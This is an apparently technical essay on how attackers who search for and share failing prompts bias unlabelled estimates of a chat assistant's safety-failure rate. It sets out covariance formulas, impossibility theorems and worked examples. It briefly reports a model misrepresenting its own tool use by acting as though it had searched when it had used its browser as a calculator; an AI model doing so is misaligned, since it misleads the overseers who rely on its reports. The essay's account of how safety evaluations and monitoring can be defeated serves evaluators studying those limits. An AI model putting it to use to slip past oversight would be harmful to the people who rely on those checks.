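# Why adversarial input selection breaks the covariate-shift assumptions of unlabelled evaluation

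## What unlabelled evaluation estimates and what it assumes

Unlabelled evaluation estimates how often an AI system fails on inputs whose outputs no person has checked. An evaluator has a small set of outputs with human labels and a much larger set of inputs without them, and uses the similarity between the two sets to estimate the failure rate on the larger set from the rate on the smaller one. The methods come from statistics, where the usual concern is that the data changes for ordinary reasons, such as a new season or location. In safety evaluation, the data also changes because some users look for inputs on which the system fails and then send those. The methods' assumptions are much harder to accept for this kind of change.

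Suppose a developer has paid people to read 3,000 outputs of a chat assistant and mark as a failure each one that breaks a stated safety rule. The developer also has five million conversations that nobody has read, and wants to state the failure rate on those. At two minutes per conversation, reading them all would take one reviewer about 80 working years.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues worked on the closely related problem of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave after its release. They took conversations that users had held with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and measured the share of replies that failed. After the release, they ran the same measurement on real traffic and compared the results. They used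 about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Labels were easy to obtain because a grader model supplied them rather than people, but the traffic they had still differed from the traffic they wanted to know about.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts were on average no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The forecasts were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

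### The quantity to estimate

Write x for an input. It covers everything the system receives before it replies: the latest message, the earlier turns, any files, and the state of the tools it can use. L equals 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. A language model can answer the same input differently on different runs, so each input has a probability of failure:

m(x) = Pr(L = 1 given x).

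The labelled distribution P, with probabilities p(x), produced the inputs that have human labels. The target distribution Q, with probabilities q(x), produces the inputs whose failure rate the evaluator wants. That failure rate is the average of m over Q:

R(Q) = Σ q(x) m(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The share of failures in the labelled sample estimates the corresponding average over P, which is R(P).

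R(P) can be a poor estimate of R(Q) even if the system never changes. Suppose coding questions fail once in 1,000 times and medical questions 20 times in 1,000. If P contains nine coding questions for every medical one, then R(P) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.29%. If medical questions make up 40% of Q, then R(Q) = 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.86%. The failure rate nearly triples only because different users ask a different mix of questions.

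Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, produced the same effect in a simulation of numerical predictions. They fitted a linear model to 100 labelled observations with 50 features each, then widened or narrowed the spread of the features in 1,000 unlabelled test points. Cross-validation, the standard method of estimating error by holding back part of the labelled data, worked well when the spread was the same but was much less accurate when it differed. Estimates that also used the test points' features did better, but they assumed an explicit model of how outcomes depend on features.

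A little algebra separates what an evaluator can estimate from what has to be assumed. Let the failure probability of an input be m_P(x) under P and m_Q(x) under Q, allowing for the moment that the two might differ. Then

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] m_P(x) + Σ q(x) [m_Q(x) − m_P(x)].

The sum containing q(x) − p(x) is the effect of a change in the mix of inputs. The evaluator may be able to estimate it, because the unlabelled inputs are a sample from Q and the labels give failure rates under P. The sum containing m_Q(x) − m_P(x) is the effect of a change in the chance of failure on the same input. The evaluator assumes this sum is zero, because estimating it would require labels from Q, and there are none.

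### Covariate shift

Under that assumption, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of failure given the input stays the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces the definition to Shimodaira (2000). Natural shifts often satisfy it. For example, more people ask an assistant for recipes in December, but the assistant is as likely to fail on each recipe request as it was in June.

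Covariate shift is distinct from label shift and concept shift. Label shift, which Kimura and Hino call target shift, is a change in the overall share of failures while the mix of inputs within the failing group and within the non-failing group stays the same. Concept shift is a change in m itself, as when a developer tightens the safety rule and a previously acceptable output becomes a failure.

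Kimura and Hino also discuss a closely related condition. The choice of which inputs to label may depend on the input, but among identical inputs it must not depend on whether the output failed. If a developer labels twice as many English conversations as French ones, they can correct for language later. But labelling the conversations that users complained about breaks the condition, because people complain about failures.

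For a model that nobody is updating, the covariate-shift assumption seems to hold almost automatically. If x contains everything the system receives, the same x has the same chance of failure whoever sends it. But the recorded x may leave something out. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. To locate the source of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. This removed differences in the mix of conversations, so any remaining mismatch with the real rates had to come from differences between the test environment and the live one. They attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to the environment. The model was receiving something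 in production that it did not receive in the test, so m was different for what looked like the same x. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which is decent evidence that the mix of ordinary traffic changes only mildly from one release to the next.

### Overlap

Covariate shift lets us apply failure rates from P to Q only for inputs that P can produce. Overlap is the assumption that every kind of input that can occur under Q also occurs under P, meaning p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0. A tax assistant whose labelled sample covers a whole year meets this assumption, because the rush before the filing deadline changes the proportions of topics but adds no new ones.

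Where overlap fails, more labels from P do not help. If 5% of Q consists of inputs that P never produces, the failure rate on that part could be anything from zero to 100%, so R(Q) could lie anywhere in a range five percentage points wide. In statistical terms, R(Q) is not identified, which means that even an unlimited amount of the available data would not fix its value.

Knowing only that an input has nonzero probability under P is also of little use. A kind of input that makes up one in a million of P and one in a hundred of Q satisfies p(x) > 0, yet 3,000 labels will almost certainly include no example of it. Proofs therefore tend to need a stronger condition, that the importance weight q(x)/p(x) never exceeds some number B. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) imposes this condition in a method for deciding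 when a developer has tested enough. The method requires the tester to know the ratio as well as to bound it. The tester can guarantee the bound by drawing a fraction 1/B of the test inputs from Q itself, because p(x) is then at least q(x)/B for every input. If one test input in ten comes from Q, B is 10. This only works for a tester who can already sample from Q, which is often not possible before a release.

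*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a study by two of the OpenAI researchers, gives a sense of how thin overlap affects accuracy under natural shift. It used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with older ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent OpenAI models write new replies in roughly 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in current traffic. The predictions fell within a factor of about eleven of the real rate 95% of the time, which is loose but surprisingly good for data two to three years old. Errors were much larger for six kinds of misbehaviour, about 37 times larger on a raw average, though a few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure. These were the kinds most tied to agentic work, in which a model carries out a task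 over many steps with tools, and WildChat contains very little such work. The study did not isolate overlap as the cause, but the larger errors occurred where thin overlap would be expected to produce them.

### Groups of similar inputs

A few inputs recur (3% of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample consisted of a single greeting), but hardly any longer conversation occurs twice, so evaluators cannot rely on overlap between exact texts. Instead, they sort inputs into groups and treat the members of a group as alike. A group might be a topic, a range of scores, or a region of an embedding, which is a numerical representation that places similar texts close together.

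Write Q(g) for the share of Q that falls in group g, and r(g, P) and r(g, Q) for the failure rate within the group under each distribution. The evaluator computes

Σ Q(g) r(g, P), while the true rate is R(Q) = Σ Q(g) r(g, Q).

The two agree if r(g, P) = r(g, Q) for every group. This is guaranteed if the grouping is fine enough that m(x) is the same for all members of a group, because r(g, ·) then doesn't depend on which members are sampled. Requests to translate restaurant menus are plausibly such a group. Next month's menus will come from different restaurants, but there is no reason for the translations to fail more often.

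"Questions about medicines" is a worse group. Suppose the model fails on 5% of overdose questions and 0.1% of other medicine questions. If overdose questions make up 2% of the group under P, the group's failure rate is about 0.2%. If they make up 10% under Q, it is about 0.6%. If the group as a whole is no more common under Q than under P, the evaluator's estimate stays the same even though the group's true failure rate triples.

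Covariate shift and overlap are in tension, and the choice of groups determines which assumption fails. If each complete text is treated as a separate input, covariate shift holds nearly by construction, but overlap fails. Grouping texts into a dozen broad topics makes overlap easy to satisfy but allows the failure rate within a topic to change. Evaluators have to choose a grouping between these extremes, and they cannot check that choice from unlabelled inputs alone, because r(g, Q) depends on labels they do not have.

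### A target distribution that does not react

All of this assumes that Q is one fixed distribution that does not depend on the model or the estimator. School holidays cause a shift that fits this assumption, because they change what people ask in July regardless of which model is deployed or which estimator is used to evaluate it.

Ordinary usage fits the assumption only roughly. OpenAI says a major concern is that any release will itself shift the inputs, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do. Williams and colleagues add that world events, new third-party tools and seasonal patterns can also shift the inputs, and they treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. In their weekly figures, the median variation in failure rates within a single deployment was larger than the median variation between neighbouring deployments. Not all of that variation came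 from users, because OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

Li and colleagues explain why some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. If each test is a coin toss and the coin's bias can change arbitrarily between tosses, past tosses provide no information about the next one, and no method can tell a tester when the chance of failure has become small. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they estimate the probability that the next output will show a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. That probability can only fall as testing goes on, so an upper bound on its past value still holds later. When a person is hunting for failures, the chance of failure is not guaranteed to move in a known direction, so an earlier bound may no longer hold.

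### What a test without failures can show

Even if P and Q are identical, the rarity of failures limits what a few thousand labels can show. Take n independent inputs from P and suppose that none of them produces a failure. If the true rate is R, the probability of this clean result is (1 − R)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − R)^n = 0.05, which gives R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

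The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. For the developer who found no failures in 3,000 labels, the bound is 0.1%. At that rate, five million conversations would include 5,000 failures. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate that a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 100,000 samples.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) illustrates the limits of direct sampling when failures are rare. The study estimates failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from batches of 1,024 outputs, labelled by automatic checks instead of humans. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures for most of the targets. A batch of 1,024 with no failures bounds the rate at about 0.3%, around a hundred times the lowest rates in the study.

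The 3/n rule also assumes that a labeller recognises every failure on sight. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed more cautiously that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate they could expect to detect was 0.00286%, compared with 0.0004% under the 3/n rule.

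The rule bounds R(P), and bounding R(Q) requires the other assumptions. If covariate shift holds and q(x)/p(x) never exceeds B, then R(Q) is at most B times R(P), and the bound on the target becomes 3B/n. With 3,000 clean labels and B equal to 10, that is 1%. Dividing the labels among many groups also loosens the bound for each group. If a developer spreads 3,000 labels evenly over 100 groups, each group gets 30, and even if all 30 are clean, its failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

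### Three families of estimator

Estimators that try to get from P to Q with few labels fall into three families:

- Reweighting counts each labelled example by its importance weight q(x)/p(x), so that the labelled sample imitates Q.
- Confidence and disagreement methods infer the failure rate on Q from the system's own confidence scores, or from how often two models give different answers.
- Judge-plus-correction methods have an automated model, the judge, predict the human label, and use a small number of real human labels to correct for its mistakes, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

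Each of these methods estimates something on P and applies it to Q. Reweighting uses the failure rate for each kind of input, confidence and disagreement methods use the relation between those signals and failure, and judge-based methods use the judge's error rate.

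## How choosing inputs for their failures biases the estimate

Suppose the developer changes neither the chat assistant nor the safety rule, and a user searches for a prompt on which the assistant fails, finds one, and sends it. The assistant would have been just as likely to fail on that prompt if it had appeared in the labelled sample by chance. So m(x) is the same under P and Q, only the distribution of inputs has changed, and the attack looks like an ordinary covariate shift.

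*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), a comparison of methods for choosing test inputs, lists adversarial inputs as a type of covariate shift, alongside corrupted inputs and natural changes of data. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead treats adversarial shift as a separate category, in which an agent chooses inputs to make the system err. The two classifications are compatible, because the first concerns the relation between an input and its label and the second concerns how the input came to be sent. How an input came to be sent matters a great deal for estimating a failure rate, because an attack preserves covariate shift for complete inputs, but evaluators almost never work with complete inputs.

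### Why covariate shift on complete inputs is not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, point out that if no input occurs in both samples, as is nearly the case with long prompts, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift, so the assumption holds but doesn't constrain the labels. Even if an evaluator is certain that a prompt from Q would have failed equally often under P, they have no failure rate to carry over unless someone labelled that prompt under P.

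Evaluators therefore use groups. This requires each group's failure rate to be the same under P and Q. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that guarantees this. Let h(x) be a summary of the input x, such as its group. If the label depends on x only through h(x), and every summary that occurs under Q also occurs under P, then reweighting by h(x) alone converges to the correct error rate as the amount of data grows.

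Topics and embedding regions are unlikely to satisfy this condition for safety failures, because they leave out details of wording that can decide whether the system fails. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a related problem in work by Johansson and colleagues, who made two sets of inputs look alike by learning a common representation of them. The resulting classifiers could still do badly on the target inputs, partly because the representation was not invertible, meaning it had discarded information about the original input. Grouping failures instead of inputs can also hide differences. Li and colleagues test a rule that counts a new failure as already seen if the embedding of its description is close enough to that of an earlier failure. How many new failures this rule misses depends on what the embedding leaves out.

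An attacker can exploit differences between inputs that the grouping ignores. For example, 200 rewordings of one question about medicine doses might share a topic label and have nearly the same embedding, though only one makes the assistant fail. Someone who picks a rewording at random causes a failure 0.5% of the time, while an attacker who has tried all 200 and sends only that one causes a failure every time. An evaluator who sees only the group cannot tell these two people apart.

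### When the same text can be harmful or harmless

Sometimes even the complete text does not determine the chance of failure. Suppose a safety rule forbids helping with fraud but allows material for staff training, and a user asks for a realistic email in which a bank tells a customer to confirm their account details. The assistant always writes the email. If 2% of the people who send this request under P intend fraud, and 70% do under Q, the failure probability for the same text rises from 2% to 70%.

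Write u for the sender's purpose, or for any other fact that the recorded input leaves out. Then

m_P(x) = Σ p(u given x) m(x, u) and m_Q(x) = Σ q(u given x) m(x, u),

where each sum runs over the possible values of u. Even if m(x, u) never changes, m_P(x) and m_Q(x) differ when the mix of purposes behind the text differs. Covariate shift then fails in its strict form. The same thing happens if an attacker controls a web page that the assistant reads before replying and the log doesn't include the page.

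A developer can keep the sender's intentions from affecting the label by writing a rule that refers only to the content of the output. But the measured failure rate will then count the training email and the fraudulent one alike, which may not be what the developer wanted to measure.

Reweighting cannot correct for a hidden change of purpose, because it uses only the frequencies of visible inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, makes this point about any shift that changes outcomes but not the distribution of inputs. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is then 1 for every input, so reweighting does not change the estimate. Such shifts are also hard to detect. In the study's tests, monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

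Some methods correct for people's decisions about which outcomes to label, but they need the reasons for those decisions to be recorded. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines such a correction with one for covariate shift. On a database of hospital records, the combined estimator tracked the true error more accurately than methods that handle only one of the two problems. It assumes that the choice of which outcomes to label depends on observed features, which can be reasonable for medical records because they may contain much of what the staff based their decisions on. But an attacker chooses prompts according to whether earlier attempts worked, and the text of the final prompt doesn't contain that history.

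### The bias as a covariance

The hidden-purpose problem aside, suppose that m(x) really is the same under P and Q. The error from grouping then has an exact formula. As before, Q(g) is the share of target inputs in group g, and r(g, P) and r(g, Q) are the group's failure rates under the two distributions. Write P(g) for the group's share of P, and define

v(x) = q(x given g) / p(x given g).

This is the relative frequency of an input within its own group. If v(x) = 5, the input makes up five times as large a share of the group under Q as under P. The full importance weight is the product of two factors:

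q(x)/p(x) = [Q(g)/P(g)] × v(x).

An evaluator can estimate Q(g)/P(g) by counting how many inputs fall in each group. Estimating v(x) would require knowing how often individual prompts occur, so group reweighting in effect sets v(x) to 1.

Assume for now that P can produce every input that Q can. The group's failure rate under Q is

r(g, Q) = Σ q(x given g) m(x) = Σ p(x given g) v(x) m(x) = E_P[vL given g],

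where E_P is the average over inputs and labels drawn from P. The average of v within the group is Σ p(x given g) v(x) = Σ q(x given g) = 1. Therefore

r(g, Q) − r(g, P) = E_P[vL given g] − E_P[v given g] E_P[L given g] = Cov_P(v, L given g).

Multiplying by Q(g) and adding up the groups gives the true failure rate minus the reweighted estimate:

R(Q) − Σ Q(g) r(g, P) = Σ Q(g) Cov_P(v, L given g).

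If the inputs that become more common within a group are the ones that fail, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. More labels from P make r(g, P) more precise but don't change the covariance, so with enough labels the evaluator gets a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

If Q includes inputs that P never produces, there is an additional term. Let s(g) be the share of such inputs among the target inputs in group g, and r_new(g) their failure rate. The group then adds

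Q(g) s(g) [r_new(g) − r(g, P)]

to the error. As with any failure of overlap, labels from P provide no information about r_new(g). If a whole group is missing from P, r(g, P) doesn't exist either.

Natural shifts can leave the covariance close to zero for two reasons. The group may be uniform, like the requests to translate menus, or the mix within the group may change in a way unrelated to failure. For example, more of December's recipe requests are for Christmas biscuits, but there is no obvious reason for biscuit recipes to break a safety rule more often than soup recipes. Natural shifts can also make the covariance negative. If users learn that the assistant is bad at a task and stop asking for it, failing inputs become rarer within their group, and the estimate is too high.

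Someone who chooses prompts because they fail makes v depend on L directly. For a simple model of this, suppose each prompt either always fails or never does. In group g, a fraction a of the attackers' messages are prompts that they know to fail, picked at random from the group's failing prompts, and the remaining messages are like the group's ordinary traffic. Then

r(g, Q) = a + (1 − a) r(g, P), so Cov_P(v, L given g) = a [1 − r(g, P)].

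For a group that rarely fails, the covariance is almost equal to a. It can be anywhere from zero to nearly one, depending on what the attackers know and how strongly they can select. A low failure rate under P therefore offers little protection, because an attacker only needs to have found some of the group's failing prompts, even if they are rare under P.

### An example with three groups

Suppose an evaluator sorts the assistant's inputs into everyday requests, sensitive topics, and requests close to the limits of the safety rule. These make up 90%, 9% and 1% of P and have failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The average failure rate under P is

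0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.28%.

Traffic from attackers is spread differently, with 50% in the everyday group, 30% in the sensitive group and 20% in the borderline group. The evaluator can see these shares without any labels, and reweights accordingly:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.35%.

The estimate has gone up by a factor of eight, but it is correct only if the attackers pick at random within each group. If 59% of their messages are prompts they know cause failures, the true failure rate is 60%.

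| Group | Share of P | Share of attack traffic | Failure rate under P | Failure rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 90% | 50% | 0.1% | 59.1% |
| Sensitive topics | 9% | 30% | 1% | 59.4% |
| Borderline requests | 1% | 20% | 10% | 63.1% |
| Overall | 100% | 100% | 0.28% | 60% |

This is not visible in the group weights. Everyday requests get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, because they are less common in the attack traffic than in P. The correct weight for an everyday prompt that fails is about 328, and using 0.56 instead accounts for about half of the missing 57.65 percentage points.

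Comparing the attackers with a class of students who are curious about what the assistant will discuss shows how little the unlabelled data helps. The students send prompts drawn at random from the three groups, in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and cause failures 2.35% of the time. Any estimator that uses only the labelled sample and the group of each new input gives the same answer for the students as for the attackers, even with millions of messages.

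The bias can still be large when attackers are a small minority. If they send 1% of all messages, the true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.28% + 0.01 × 60%, or 0.88%, about three times the 0.28% rate for ordinary users alone. The reweighted estimate rises only to 0.99 × 0.28% + 0.01 × 2.35%, or 0.30%. In five million conversations, the evaluator would expect about 15,000 failures when there were really about 44,000.

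Using finer groups solves this problem if some visible feature separates the prompts that attackers send from the rest of their group, and if the labelled sample is large enough to show that prompts with this feature fail. With 3,000 labels from P, the evaluator would expect roughly three failures in each of the three groups. Three failures give little evidence of what a failing prompt looks like, particularly in the everyday group, where they are spread among 2,700 labels.

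The tension between covariate shift and overlap also applies to finer groups, which reduce the covariance within each group but leave more target inputs in groups with no labelled members. Changing the groups moves uncertainty from one term of the formula to the other without adding information about which prompts fail.

### Impossibility results for learning

It's natural to ask whether a cleverer method could get around this. Ben-David and colleagues studied the question for domain adaptation, the problem of learning a classifier for Q from labelled inputs drawn from P and unlabelled inputs drawn from Q. They considered three assumptions that researchers had used to justify such methods. One is covariate shift. Another is that P and Q look similar without labels. They measure the difference as

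d = 2 × the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A ranges over the sets of inputs on which two of the classifiers under consideration could disagree. The remaining assumption is that some classifier h in this class does well on both distributions, so that the combined error

λ = the smallest value of Err_P(h) + Err_Q(h)

is small.

Ben-David and colleagues show that covariate shift doesn't guarantee much. Their example uses numbered, evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1. P is uniform over the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0, and Q is uniform over the even-numbered points, which all have label 1. The classifiers are thresholds that predict 1 to their left and 0 to their right. Covariate shift holds because P and Q share no points. If the points are close enough together, d can be as small as we like, because any interval contains nearly equal shares of P and Q. Yet the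 threshold that fits P perfectly is wrong about nearly all of Q.

If label 1 means a failure and the groups are short intervals of the line, every labelled input in every group is safe, so the reweighted estimate is 0% while the true failure rate is 100%. P and Q have no points in common in this example, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the result still holds if the missing points have a very small probability. If even-numbered points make up one in 100,000 of P, overlap holds and the covariance within each group is 0.99999. A sample of 3,000 labels then has a 97% chance of including none of those points.

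They use this construction to prove that covariate shift and a small distance d together are not enough for learning. Suppose two candidate labelling rules both give label 0 to the odd-numbered points, but one gives label 1 to all the even-numbered points and the other gives them label 0. A learner sees the same labelled and unlabelled data in either case, so it cannot tell which rule is correct. Whatever classifier it outputs, the error rates on Q under the two rules add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. It follows that for any learning method and any sample sizes, one of the rules makes the error at least 50% with probability at least one half.

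Their other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small combined error λ are also insufficient together. Here Q lies entirely within a short stretch at the end of the line, where P has little probability mass, and the points of P and Q again alternate within that stretch. Under either candidate rule, some threshold has low error on both distributions, since mistakes in that stretch add little to the error under P. But each rule needs a different threshold, and the learner cannot know which to choose.

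Attackers can produce either situation. If they select prompts from familiar topics, d is small and λ is large. If they move to a topic that ordinary users rarely ask about, a good classifier for both kinds of traffic may exist, but the labelled data isn't enough to find it.

Learning is possible if both d and λ are small. An earlier result by Ben-David and other colleagues, which the 2010 paper cites, shows that for every classifier h in the class,

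|Err_Q(h) − Err_P(h)| ≤ λ + d.

Covariate shift does not appear in this bound, and the 2010 paper describes it as redundant when the other two assumptions hold. However, λ depends on labels from Q. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* calls λ a nonestimable term that usually takes at least some labelled target data to quantify. In the three-group example, taking all classifiers that predict failure from the group alone, λ is about 2.6% for the students, because predicting "no failure" everywhere is wrong 0.28% of the time under P and 2.35% of the time under Q. For the attackers, λ is about 56%. The unlabelled data is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which value of λ applies.

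Ben-David and colleagues also describe two learning problems with identical labelled and unlabelled data in which reweighting has opposite effects. In the first, reweighting reduces the classifier's error on Q from 100% to nearly zero. The second problem reverses the labels of the target inputs, so reweighting raises the error from zero to nearly 100%. The covariate-shift assumption fails in the second problem, as it does when the purpose behind a text changes. A developer with only this data would have no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

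### Impossibility results for estimating a failure rate

These theorems concern learning a classifier, which is harder than estimating a failure rate. A learner has to decide how to label each input, whereas an evaluator needs only one number and can sometimes get it without knowing which inputs fail, as when a random audit of Q finds 12 failures in 1,000 labels. So a proof that learning is impossible doesn't by itself show that estimation is impossible.

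In this case, the argument about two indistinguishable rules does apply. Suppose all the even-numbered points are failures under one rule and none are under the other. R(Q) is then either 100% or 0%, but the evaluator has the same data under both rules. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 50 percentage points under either rule, and any other estimate is wrong by more under one of them.

Garg and colleagues consider an evaluator with unlimited data, who knows the complete labelled distribution P and the complete distribution of inputs under Q. They make no assumptions about the classifier being evaluated. They prove in Proposition 1 that its accuracy on Q is identified if and only if the available information and assumptions determine a unique probability of each label given each input under Q.

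If the label probabilities under Q are known, we can compute any classifier's accuracy by averaging over Q. Conversely, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities are compatible with everything the evaluator knows. We can construct a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first set gives label 1 a higher probability than the second set does, and 1 wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first set than under the second. The evaluator cannot tell which set is correct, so the classifier's accuracy is not identified.

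The proof uses a classifier chosen to expose the difference, so the accuracy of a particular system might still be identified. Two sets of label probabilities could disagree about individual inputs but imply the same average failure rate. An evaluator who relies on this needs a reason to expect the disagreements to cancel, but attackers who select for failures push all the errors in the same direction.

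The proposition implies Corollary 1, which is that without assumptions on the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with a case in which the same labelled data and target inputs are compatible with both covariate shift and label shift, but the two assumptions lead to different error rates. They claim that the error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. A sign error in their appendix hides exceptions, such as a classifier with a cut-off halfway between two classes that are equally common in the labelled data. But the corollary only needs one classifier for which the error rates differ.

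The gap can be large. Suppose 10% of the messages in P mention a medicine, and the assistant fails on 20% of those and 2% of the others, for an overall failure rate of 3.8%. In the target traffic, 28% of messages mention a medicine. If the failure rates within the two groups are unchanged, then

R(Q) = 0.28 × 20% + 0.72 × 2% = 7.0%.

But perhaps this is label shift, and failures have become more common without changing in kind. Under P, 52.6% of failures mention a medicine, and so do 8.3% of the messages that do not fail. For 28% of the target messages to mention one, R(Q) must satisfy

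0.526 R(Q) + 0.083 [1 − R(Q)] = 0.28, which gives R(Q) = 44%.

Growing interest in medicines among ordinary users could produce the first situation. Attackers who repeatedly send prompts picked at random from those that have already failed would produce the second. The evaluator sees the same 28% in both cases and must choose between 7% and 44% based on what they believe about the senders.

### How much data it would take to match individual inputs

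An evaluator might hope to avoid groups by collecting so much data that individual inputs do recur. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show how much that could require, even in very favourable conditions. In one of their theorems, which the survey restates, there are |X| possible inputs and the importance weight never exceeds 2. The learner also knows that under Q either every input has label 1 or every input has label 0. A single labelled example from Q would settle the matter. Without one, no method can reach error ε with probability 1 − δ unless the labelled and unlabelled samples together contain at least

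√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

inputs, for any ε and δ that add up to less than one half.

To see why it is so hard, suppose Q covers half of the inputs that P covers, all with the same label, and the other half have the opposite label. About half of the labelled sample then has label 1 whichever label Q's inputs have, so the learner has to find out which labelled inputs belong to Q. If inputs have no useful similarities, it can only do this by finding an input that appears in both samples. Such matches start to appear when the samples reach about the square root of the number of possible inputs, just as 23 people are enough for a likely shared birthday among 365 days.

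For text, even the square root is enormous. If a message had 100 positions with only two possible words in each, there would be 2^100 possible messages. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the samples would need to contain nearly 10^15 messages. A second theorem assumes that similar inputs have similar labels, but for inputs described by d numbers, the required sample still grows exponentially with d.

These results are formally about learning, but here they also apply to estimation. If label 1 means failure, the system fails either on every target input or on none. Estimating R(Q) with an error of less than 50 percentage points would therefore be enough to determine which case holds, and so to learn the correct classifier.

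Ben-David and Urner do find a use for unlabelled data. Under some additional conditions, most of the large sample can be unlabelled target inputs, and no more labels are needed than in ordinary learning. This is more encouraging than the result for learning without shift. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) conclude that unlabelled data cannot improve the guarantees on sample size in that setting without very strong assumptions. But five million unlabelled conversations are still far too few if the number of possible inputs is around 2^100.

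### Averages over possible problems

All these impossibility results concern the worst case, and one can object that the worst case is unusual. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, make this objection to earlier theory, which they consider overly pessimistic because of the attention it gives to hard but rare problems. They instead put a probability distribution over the possible combinations of P, Q and labelling rule, and measure a learner's average error. For given data, the lowest achievable error on Q is

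1 − E_Q[the probability of the most likely label, given the data],

where E_Q is the average over target inputs.

If the two candidate rules for the even-numbered points are equally likely, the lowest achievable error is 50%, so averaging makes no difference. If experience suggests that one of them is correct 99 times out of 100, the lowest achievable error is 1%. Averaging therefore helps to the extent that the evaluator has good reason to think some labelling rules are more likely than others.

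There may well be such grounds for natural shifts, because nobody chooses them to cause failures and past seasons or releases give some record of how the mix of inputs tends to change. With attackers, the distribution over possible problems has to account for how people search for failures and what they do after finding one. A combination that was rare in past traffic can become common as soon as someone discovers that it works.

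## How repeated attempts turn a low average failure rate into a high one

Few attackers know in advance which prompts will make an assistant fail. They find out by trying prompts, keeping and varying the ones that work, and perhaps sharing them. Each of these steps moves the target distribution Q towards failures, and for some steps the size of the shift is easy to calculate.

Suppose someone draws prompts from a starting distribution Q0, sends each one once, and afterwards resends only the prompts that produced a failure. A prompt with failure probability m(x) is kept with probability m(x), so the new distribution and its failure rate are

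q1(x) = q0(x) m(x) / R(Q0) and R(Q1) = R(Q0) + Var(m) / R(Q0),

where Var(m) is the variance of m over Q0. The added term is the covariance from the bias formula, and here it comes from nothing more than resending. If every prompt fails equally often, the variance is zero and keeping the successful ones gains nothing. But if one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do, a single round of selection raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 100%.

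Varying a successful prompt helps the attacker to the extent that similar prompts fail at similar rates.

Once someone shares a prompt that causes a failure, others can use it without searching for one themselves. If 1,000 people each make ten independent attempts, with a 0.01% chance of failure per attempt, each person has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a prompt. The chance that at least one of them finds one is 63%, and if that person posts it, all 1,000 can use it.

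### The chance of at least one failure

That 63% comes from a short formula. If each attempt independently produces a failure with probability p, all N attempts pass without one with probability (1 − p)^N. So

Pr(at least one failure in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a p = 0.1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in N = 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 3,000 attempts it is 95%, consistent with the 3/n rule, under which a failure rate of 3/n gives an attacker about a 95% chance of at least one failure in n attempts.

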